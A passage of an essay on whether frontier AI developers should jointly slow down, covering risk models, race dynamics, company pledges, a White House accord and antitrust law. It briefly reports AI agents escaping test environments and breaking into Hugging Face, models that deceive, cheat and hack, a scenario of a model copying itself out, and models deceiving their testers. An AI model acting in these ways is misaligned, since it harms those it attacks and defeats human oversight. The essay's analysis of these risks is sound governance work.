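Amodei gives two reasons for wanting more time. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, so their abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. They have also begun to escape control on a small scale. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet.

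More time helps only if people use it well. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of powerful models from the weak ones they had. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study how these faults arise and try to correct them. Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" of such work could greatly reduce the risk. It would also give the public more time to decide how it wants AI used, and companies more time to secure their models against theft.

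In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how much depends on the productivity of safety research. In the main scenario, a developer must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below roughly 1 per cent and reach each level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

1. Without safety research, the danger from the final model would be about 57 times the limit.
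2. The developer must therefore halve the danger about 5.8 times.
3. If it puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months.
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so with a year's delay it may take 30.

If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits. If it is somewhat more productive than that, the developer can meet them by doing only safety research at first and then following the full-speed schedule, reaching each level of capability up to 12 months late. The chance of catastrophe is then 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Gan's figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, where Larsen and Dean work, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. A pause without safety research could even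 increase the danger, because people would use the existing models for longer and the next model would be no safer.

Slowing down might also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out this argument on behalf of those who favour it. Researchers may learn to control powerful models mainly by studying them and using them as assistants, in which case they need the next generation to make progress. Amodei replies that today's models already offer almost endless things to learn. If that is right, a year of work on them will be useful, but researchers might run out of things to learn from them during a much longer freeze.

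### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence could save many of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing, and compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Rendall and colleagues add that very capable AI might also promote peace by easing scarcity and helping to monitor arms-control agreements.

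Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Let *x* be the chance that building it kills everyone at once. Building it increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true if *x* is below about 97 per cent.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. To find out how long to wait, Bostrom assumes that the risk declines at a steady rate *r* as safety research continues. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence, 1 in 40, and *m*₁ the rate with it, 1 in 1,400. People should then wait until the risk has fallen to

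(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Before that point, another year of safety research saves more years of life than waiting loses. The table applies this formula:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| **20%** | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
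| **50%** | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile if safety research progresses very slowly, and it doesn't need to last long if research progresses very quickly. A delay of many years makes sense only when the risk is high and progress is moderate. But several of the delays that Bostrom's formula recommends exceed a year, even though it counts only the life expectancy of people now alive. His argument is therefore a serious objection to a long ban, but not to a one-year slowdown if the risk is 20 per cent and research can halve it each year.

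Bostrom disagrees with Amodei about when to slow down. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he would often move quickly until then and pause for some months or years before releasing it widely. Pausing too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. But if developers wait, they will have to contain the dangerous system while they study it, and OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments.

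A slower pace need not deprive people of the AI they already have. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. But a stricter policy could cause them large losses. In Gan's model, the policy that reduces the risk to 8 per cent eliminates all the value of AI services for the first two years, and 13 per cent of it over five years.

Bostrom counts only people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to this and to treating people as if they cared mainly about their own wellbeing. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, and few would accept a large chance of everyone dying for the prospect of living to 1,000. Even people's interests in their own survival conflict because, as Bostrom points out, someone who is old or seriously ill has more reason to hurry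 than someone young and healthy.

### Who would gain from a slowdown?

A slowdown could change who builds the most powerful AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a country has a moral case for racing only if its victory would be much better for the world. Many Americans believe this is true of an American victory over China, because an authoritarian state with a decisive advantage could end political freedom everywhere, perhaps permanently. If they are right, even a small increase in the chance of a Chinese victory could outweigh a real improvement in safety.

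The American lead is short. Gan cites an estimate of four to eight months, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts it at six to nine. But China might not overtake a slower United States as soon as these figures suggest. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that American restraint would slow Chinese companies too, by leaving them less capable models to learn from and worse designs to steal. Parrack adds that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. By Parrack's estimate, a leading American developer could do research almost twice as fast as its Chinese counterpart, so it could slow down and still keep pace. This would be much less reassuring if American controls on chip exports failed during the slowdown.

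An agreement also gives power to whoever enforces it. A worldwide halt needs worldwide enforcement, and Bostrom warns that the authorities could use the same powers to control people in other ways, or turn a brief pause into a permanent ban. If armed forces were exempt, the most dangerous work might move into secret military programmes.

Racing can also concentrate power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, warns that a few leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and then seize power. It recommends giving several independent parties access to the most advanced systems. An agreement that merged all developers into one project would therefore be more dangerous than one that slowed them down but kept them separate.

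The companies might also design a slowdown to benefit themselves. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it. A freeze could protect the leaders from newcomers and cut their research costs, while leaving their customers with older models. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. Chinese critics suspect a different motive. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

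Anyone who counts results impartially has to include these losses to outsiders, but the losses depend heavily on the terms of coordination. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, so outside evaluators at AI companies would need the same backing. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore proposes that a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, set the pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines an arrangement that doesn't protect the leader at all. The trailing company is always free to race, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and waits until either the research or its rival catches up.

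### An example with numbers

To see how these considerations combine, suppose the developers are deciding whether to slow down for a year. All the inputs below are invented except the number of people alive and the number who die each year.

- If the agreement holds, the chance that AI kills everyone falls by 2 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 160 million lives on average.
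- About 62 million people die each year. If AI that came a year earlier would have saved half of them, the delay costs 31 million lives.
- If the agreement breaks down, a careless developer takes the lead and the chance that AI kills everyone rises by 1 point. That costs 80 million lives on average.
- The agreement has a 60 per cent chance of holding.

The expected gain, in millions of lives, is 0.6 × (160 − 31) − 0.4 × 80, or about 45. The table shows the gain for different inputs, and its last column also includes 100 billion future people who will live only if humanity survives.

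| Change to the example | Gain in millions of lives, people alive now | Gain in millions of lives, with 100 billion future people |
|---|---|---|
| None | +45 | +845 |
| Risk falls by only 0.5 points | −27 | −127 |
| Agreement has a 30% chance of holding | −17 | −117 |
| 30% chance, but inspectors catch cheating early, so failure adds only 0.25 points of risk | +25 | +450 |
| Delay of five years for the same 2 points | −29 | +771 |

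If we count only people alive now, the slowdown isn't worthwhile if it removes less than about 1 percentage point of risk, or if the agreement has less than a 38 per cent chance of holding. Someone who thinks the whole risk is below 1 per cent should therefore reject it, since a slowdown can't remove more risk than there is. But if a year's delay could reduce the risk by 67 percentage points, as in Gan's scenario, the slowdown would be worthwhile even if the agreement had only a 1.5 per cent chance of holding.

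Counting future people makes the biggest difference to the assessment of the five-year delay. The delay does more good than harm only if each future person counts for at least about 4 per cent as much as a person alive now. Bostrom accepts that on an impersonal view even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. But counting future people makes an agreement that will probably fail and do harm look worse, because they also lose if a careless developer takes the lead. The slowdown in the example needs at least a one in three chance of holding, however many future people we count.

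Developers who care mainly about themselves will take more risk than is rational for humanity as a whole. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more, because they stand to gain a much longer life and ignore the people who would never be born.

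### When each side thinks its own victory is best

The example assumes that everyone agrees on what a good result is. Suppose instead that two developers, A and B, each want only what is best for the world but disagree about what that is. A thinks the future would be worth 100 if A won and 60 if B won, while B thinks the reverse. Both value a catastrophe at 0.

If both hold back, each is equally likely to win and the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 70 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 10 per cent. If both race, they are again equally likely to win, but the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. This is how each developer values the results by its own standard:

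| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 76 | 65 |
| **Race** | 79 | 68 |

Neither developer is selfish, but their different views of the good give them different aims, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a sincere belief that a rival's victory would be bad for the world has the same effect as hating the rival.

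A and B agree that it would be better if both held back (76) than if both raced (68). So A can see why they should hold back together without accepting B's view of who ought to win. For a duty to bind both of them, each needs only to find joint restraint better than a race by its own standard.

The agreement becomes harder to reach if one side would lose its lead by slowing down. Suppose A would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a race but only a 60 per cent chance if both held back. A now values the race at 82 and joint restraint at 80, so it will sincerely think it right to race. Terms that preserve the parties' relative positions avoid this problem, but they can also protect the leaders from newcomers.

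### Facts, evidence and the option to slow down

Developers also disagree about the facts. When several chief executives called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reported that other technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. If one of these leaders is honest and well informed but wrong, does that leader's company still have a duty to slow down?

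The answer depends on whether duties follow the facts or the evidence. In a well-known case from Frank Jackson, a doctor can treat a skin complaint with any of three drugs. The first will certainly bring some relief. One of the other two will cure the patient completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. If duties follow the facts, the doctor should give the drug that cures. Yet any sensible doctor would give the first drug, knowing that it isn't the best of the three.

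A duty meant to guide developers before they know the outcome must also depend on the evidence they have at the time. Developers could therefore have a duty to slow down even if full speed later turns out to have been safe. As with the shared duties Schwenkenbecher describes, a developer that ignores warnings or avoids running tests has no excuse, but one that has examined the evidence carefully and still reasonably thinks the slowdown would do no good has no outcome-grounded duty to join.

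A company that disagrees with the others about the risk should still share its evidence and help set up a fair way to settle the disagreement. If each company may act on its own estimate of the risk, the most optimistic one determines how fast they all move, and that company is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

Uncertainty is a stronger reason to be able to slow down than to slow down immediately. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the next models are so dangerous that a year's delay would save 160 million lives on average, and otherwise it would save none. The delay would lose 31 million lives either way. Slowing down immediately would therefore save a net 1 million lives on average (0.2 × 160 − 31). If developers could wait for test results and slow down only if the models proved dangerous, they would save a net 26 million or so (0.2 × 129), or about 13 million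 if the tests missed half of the dangerous models. Bostrom finds that basing the decision on tests leads to better results than fixing a date in advance, even if the tests can identify little more than clearly terrible systems.

Developers can wait in this way only if they will be able to slow down together when the results arrive. They need auditors, inspectors and agreed terms beforehand, so even someone who opposes a slowdown now has a good reason to put these in place. In a June 2026 report quoted by Philstar (2026), Anthropic likewise favoured having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most capable models. The argument for waiting fails if the tests can't give a warning in time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends conservative limits because nobody knows exactly where the catastrophic threshold lies.

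The ability to speed up again matters too. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position, and prefers a pace that can be raised as well as lowered. Losing control of AI might be irreversible, but a ban that nobody could lift would also take away future choices, and people would keep dying of diseases that AI might have cured. An agreement that expired after a year unless the parties renewed it would reduce the risk of a permanent ban, if they also decided beforehand what evidence would justify renewal.

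## What have AI developers done to restrain themselves together?

Before anyone agrees to slow down, a developer can state the terms on which it would do so, make a conditional commitment to slow down, let inspectors in and support an enforcer. By early December 2026, the leading American developers had begun to do some of this, and several of their chief executives had said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. But no two of them had announced a binding agreement to slow down, and American competition law may forbid the most direct kind of agreement.

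### Early promises and joint tests

OpenAI promises in its Charter, the company's statement of principles, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The promise was still in place when Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examined how it might violate competition law.

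OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with a trustworthy project that is close to succeeding first, and to help it instead. A race would be much safer if every company in it meant such a promise. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams neglect safety because each would rather win than see a rival succeed, and a team that would gladly help the winner has little reason to do so. But Felstead points out that the Charter has no test for which projects qualify or how close to success they must be. OpenAI says only that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It would judge for itself whether a rival qualified, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had judged honestly. The promise also doesn't help several close rivals who want to slow down together, since it applies only when one trustworthy project is ahead.

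OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated more practically in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the findings. They tested only models that were already public, so customers were already exposed to any danger they found. Both companies also belonged to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, along with Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The Forum pays for independent safety research, and its members have agreed to share information, although Felstead found very few public details of how they do it. These arrangements can make models safer, but they don't limit how fast companies build new ones.

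### When rivals might not stop

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment didn't depend on what its rivals did. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that one executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

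Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and which the company still listed as its current policy on 2 December, gives its full reasoning. It describes a "collective action problem", in which the danger to society depends on what all developers do, not just one. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has also made "competitor-contingent commitments", which are meant to keep it in line with the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

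An outcome-grounded duty to hold back would take roughly this form, since Whiff shouldn't push if Poof won't. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it could have kept its old promise until it did. A promise to stop whatever rivals do also gives them some of the assurance they need before they stop too. A board member wrote that the new policy was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But binding itself that way is useful to a company that doubts its own resolve, because it makes a promise harder to break.

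A promise that depends on what rivals are already doing, rather than on what they have promised, runs into Goodin's problem, because every developer could keep it without changing anything.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines earlier policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In these policies, the companies promised to withhold models that lacked the required safeguards, and named the people or bodies who would decide. Anthropic also noted that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. Mengesha likes that this condition is open about how one company will respond to another, but objects that it only relaxes a commitment. A developer could also adopt a condition that tightens one, such as a promise to test for longer if a rival does.

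Anthropic's recommendations also suggest how an agreement could make safety less demanding. They call for developers to protect very capable models from theft by the strongest attackers who are outside any credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime wouldn't need to defend their models against one another to the same standard, which gives each a further reason to join.

### Agreement in public

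In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published different views about who should set the pace of AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to help build the systems for a credible slowdown. OpenAI argued that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments must set the rules. This argument gives a company good reason to ask governments to act, but the company can also use it as an excuse to do nothing until they do.

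In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

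John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement partly because it helps establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Researchers at rival companies might otherwise have made the same mistake as Jane's companions on the trail ride. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The statement did not commit any company to doing this, and those who added comments spoke only for themselves.

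Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The same day, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that both rivals supported the call. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed within twenty-four hours, but he thought it unclear how the industry and the government could proceed.

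Amodei did commit Anthropic to one definite step, giving outside evaluators, from an organisation such as the research group METR, the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic made this commitment without waiting for anyone else. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

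This shows that one developer's action can lead a rival to follow, so a developer shouldn't assume that its rivals' behaviour is fixed. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and Altman's reply was only a promise. If both companies do let evaluators in, they will also have a way to check later promises, because evaluators inside several companies could tell each one whether the others were keeping to an agreed limit.

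Amodei also ranked possible agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments by how hard they would be to reach. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. Amodei compared a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent. Similarly, both sides could slow down from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" and lose little of their strategic advantage.

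ABC News named competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Martin focused on the stock market. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, although Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. AI companies' shares fell in the days after the executives called for a slowdown. Martin also noted that companies' spending on AI could reach 2.5 per cent of American national income in 2027, so a decision that hurt these companies would probably affect the whole economy.

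Martin thinks the companies see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Their position is closer to an assurance game, since assurance wouldn't help in a true prisoner's dilemma. If Martin is right about what the companies want, inspectors might do more to help them coordinate than either company expects.

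### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

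The accord comes closest to a joint commitment of anything the companies did in 2026, because rivals accepted the same obligations at the same time. It requires them to take more care, but each can still build its next model as fast as it can. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors could still be useful for a later slowdown, since they already check companies' controls and could also check their use of computing power. Their value will depend on how free they are to criticise the companies they audit, and on whether they report to anyone else.

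### A delay by one company

In September Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

On 30 November, in an essay by Amodei, Anthropic announced a delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a second part of the September one. News organisations described the delay differently. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company had put off pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models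 so that safety and security measures could keep up.

Postponing pre-training delays the next model, while postponing release keeps a finished model from the public but may let the company go on using it for research. Rivals can easily see that a company hasn't released a model, but they can't confirm that it isn't training one without access to its computers.

Anthropic's delay was only six weeks, but it suggests that a company can sometimes hold back alone even when it won't promise to. It also gives rivals better evidence of sincerity than a speech does, because a company that only wanted others to slow down would have little reason to hold back itself. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish restraint.

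The steps differ in what kind of commitment they involve and in how far outsiders can check them:

| Step | Kind of step | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's promise to assist a rival** | Conditional commitment | No, because OpenAI decides when the condition holds |
| **Tests of each other's models, 2025** | Joint act | Yes, from the published findings |
| **Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors** | Conditional commitment | Partly, through published risk reports and outside reviewers |
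| **The employees' statement, July** | Statement | It contains no promise to check |
| **Executives' support for a slower pace, September** | Statement | It contains no definite promise to check |
| **Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI** | Unilateral commitment, then a matching promise | Yes, once the evaluators are at work |
| **The White House accord** | Joint voluntary commitment | Partly, through independent audits |
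| **Anthropic's delay** | Unilateral act | A missing release is visible, but a delay in training is not |

The companies have made more progress on inspection than on stating terms. A rival's board still can't tell from the executives' statements in September how much slower OpenAI or xAI would go, for how long, or in return for what. Mengesha worries that in a crisis companies would discuss such questions for the first time, or without knowing how the others were reasoning. Developers also don't know where the dangerous threshold lies, and in experiments modelled on climate change, people who wanted to cooperate invested much less in avoiding a disaster when they faced the same uncertainty.

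Mengesha proposes a public registry to fill this gap. A government body would publish a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but can't yet improve itself. Each developer would file a dated plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. Regulators could look for plans that clash or leave something undone, and could show the plans only to the companies concerned. To discourage empty promises, a company might post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own conditions for acting were met. Developers could state their terms without first agreeing on how likely a disaster is.

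### What competition law allows

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". In the United States the main difficulty is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they normally skip this weighing and condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. If rivals agree to delay models that their customers want, a court may well treat the agreement as a restriction of output.

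Felstead assesses four versions of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, in which one developer's discovery of a dangerous model leads the others to stop similar work:

| Version | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the developers have made no agreement |
| **Pausing agreement** | Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a test | Considerable, because a court may condemn it outright |
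| **Mutual auditor** | Each developer signs with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Uncertain |
| **Legal requirement** | A law or regulation orders the pause | None for obeying it |

A mutual auditor may still look like a way for rivals to restrict one another's output. Developers could defend it by citing a Supreme Court case about college sports. The court declined to condemn the colleges' agreement outright, because teams can't offer a contest unless they agree on some rules. Developers could argue that they can't offer safe frontier models without common rules either. Their argument would be stronger if the auditor were independent and the tests objective.

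Conditional commitments raise a similar difficulty, though Felstead doesn't discuss them in this form. A developer that offers to stop on 1 March if four named rivals sign the same commitment is in effect proposing an agreement to pause. It would be safer for the developer to adopt its own policy without any understanding with its rivals. It could also make the offer conditional on official clearance as well as the rivals' signatures.

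Most cooperation on safety is probably lawful. Felstead thinks testing one another's models, sharing incident reports and building models together for safety tests are unlikely to cause serious legal trouble. The risk is greater when companies coordinate on commercial matters. They shouldn't agree on a minimum price for their safest models, even to pay for safety research, or leave business customers to one company and consumers to another. They should also be wary of exchanging pricing plans and release dates, which complicates a joint slowdown because it would largely involve coordinating those dates.

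Even lawful cooperation can look risky to a company's lawyers. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state governments and private parties can all bring cases, and a company that loses a private one may have to pay three times the damage. Felstead surveys several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- **Amend the research law.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research, and lets participants limit damages to the actual loss. It doesn't cover restrictions on output. Congress could add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.
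- **Exempt the sharing of safety information.** Congress did this for cyber threats in 2015, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for the risks of frontier models.
- **Issue new guidelines.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. New ones could describe the safety work that the agencies won't challenge, but private parties could still sue and a later administration could change course.
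- **Use the existing review procedure.** A company can describe a proposed collaboration to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond.

### From a duty to agree to a duty to ask

Competition law may prohibit a private contract to slow down, but the harm that a slowdown could prevent is just as serious. An outcome-grounded duty rests on that harm, so a legal bar changes what the duty requires without removing it. Developers that are willing to slow down together must be willing to ask for permission, as Aas's restaurant customer must go and get cash, unless asking would be pointless or would do more harm than good.

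Asking for legal guidance or help takes much less effort than building a frontier model, so a developer that blames competition law for not coordinating should be able to show what it has asked for. Anthropic can do this. According to Felstead, it asked American regulators in 2024 to explain what safety coordination the law permits, and Amodei's essay calls for government support for forms of coordination that are legally difficult. Altman said that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of work with evaluators and joint tests, but a binding agreement on pace probably needs an exemption or a law.

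Legal risk can also prevent coordination by making it less attractive. In the earlier example that began as a prisoner's dilemma, fines, customers' rewards, liability and shared research reduced the confidence each company needed in its rival to 33 per cent. Joint restraint was then worth 4.5 to each company. If the prospect of lawsuits lowers that value to 4, the confidence needed rises to 50 per cent. If the value falls to 3.5 or less, no level of confidence is enough, because each company does at least as well by carrying on while its rival holds back. A clear ruling that the agreement is lawful could therefore help coordination as much as another year of building trust.

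Someone who grounds duties in outcomes can't rule out that developers could have a duty to make an illegal agreement, but such an agreement would probably work badly. The companies would have to hide it or risk being sued. If they hid it, outside inspectors couldn't openly check it, and a company that felt cheated could hardly ask a court to enforce it. Competition law also protects customers from dominant companies that present a cartel as a safety measure, and that protection is another outcome to weigh.

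If the government refuses permission, developers have no duty to make the forbidden agreement, but they should still test one another's models, share incident reports and hold back alone when that helps even if others don't. They should also support a law that slows everyone down, since obeying it carries no risk under competition law. A government that refuses permission would bear some of the responsibility. States can have duties too, and one that forbids developers to hold back together but sets no limits itself needs a good reason for leaving the danger in place.

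## Does an outcome-grounded duty miss what is wrong with racing?

A developer's duty to hold back has so far depended on what holding back would achieve. But many people object that a few companies are risking everyone's lives without asking permission. On this view, a developer that exposes people to a grave risk wrongs them, whatever its rivals do. The duty is agent-relative, because it requires each developer not to impose such risks itself, even if doing so would stop others from imposing more.

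### The taxi and the bridge

Suppose you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then about to decide whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5. Nobody can reliably estimate the risk from a new model, and both the possible gain and the possible loss are far larger. Altman has also asked few or none of the eight billion people who might die, whereas the driver asks the passengers. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman an even stronger obligation to hold back.

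Jumping the gap is also a bad bet, so the case doesn't show that an outcome-based account misses anything. Suppose instead that the taxi is carrying a donor organ, and a patient will die unless it arrives on time. Jumping saves 0.99 lives on average and loses 0.04, so the expected outcome strongly favours it. Many people would still say that the driver must not jump with passengers who refuse. A duty to those passengers can explain this judgment, which an impartial count of lives can't easily do.

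The driver couldn't excuse the jump by saying that another taxi would have jumped with them anyway. Häggström considers several reasons companies race: someone else will build the technology if we don't, humanity is better off if we build it first, we can handle the danger, and the market rewards speed. These reasons may explain what the companies do, but they don't automatically excuse it. That seems right about market rewards, but it is too quick a response to building first for humanity's sake. A developer that claims it would make everyone safer by going ahead is offering a justification, and a critic has to show that the claim is false or beside the point.

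Häggström doesn't demand zero risk, since even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, but Häggström hesitates to base a prohibition on multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous loss. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction that someone would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and gives 2 per cent as his own. Häggström names no figure but thinks the actual risk is far too high, and that developers must show it is small before they release a model. Their safety tests can't show this, because no set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might deceive or manipulate its testers. Häggström concludes that building ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees is morally impermissible, and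 repeats the call to curb it in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026).

Limiting the risk of each release would not be enough. If every release carried a 2 per cent chance of extinction, 35 releases would make extinction more likely than not. To keep the combined risk of 35 releases to 2 per cent, the average risk per release could be only about 0.06 per cent. Developers would have to agree on how to divide that 2 per cent among themselves, so even someone who cares only about the risk each developer imposes on the public has a reason to want them to coordinate.

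### Risk without consent

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists thought the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but they hadn't ruled it out. We now know it couldn't have happened. If duties depend on the evidence available at the time, someone who grounds them in outcomes can say that the people in charge took an unjustified gamble. But that doesn't explain why everyone then alive might have had a personal complaint. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, John Oberdiek holds that exposing someone to a risk is itself a prima facie wrong, although it may often be justified. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, likewise assume that someone who takes undue risks can wrong people without harming them.

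People do make this kind of complaint. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, describe residents of Chandler, Arizona, who threw rocks at self-driving cars in 2018 because they feared that Google's trials were making their streets unsafe. Someone who judges the trials only by their results would ask whether the cars would eventually prevent more accidents than they caused. A resident could accept that the cars would do so and still object that nobody had consulted the neighbourhood.

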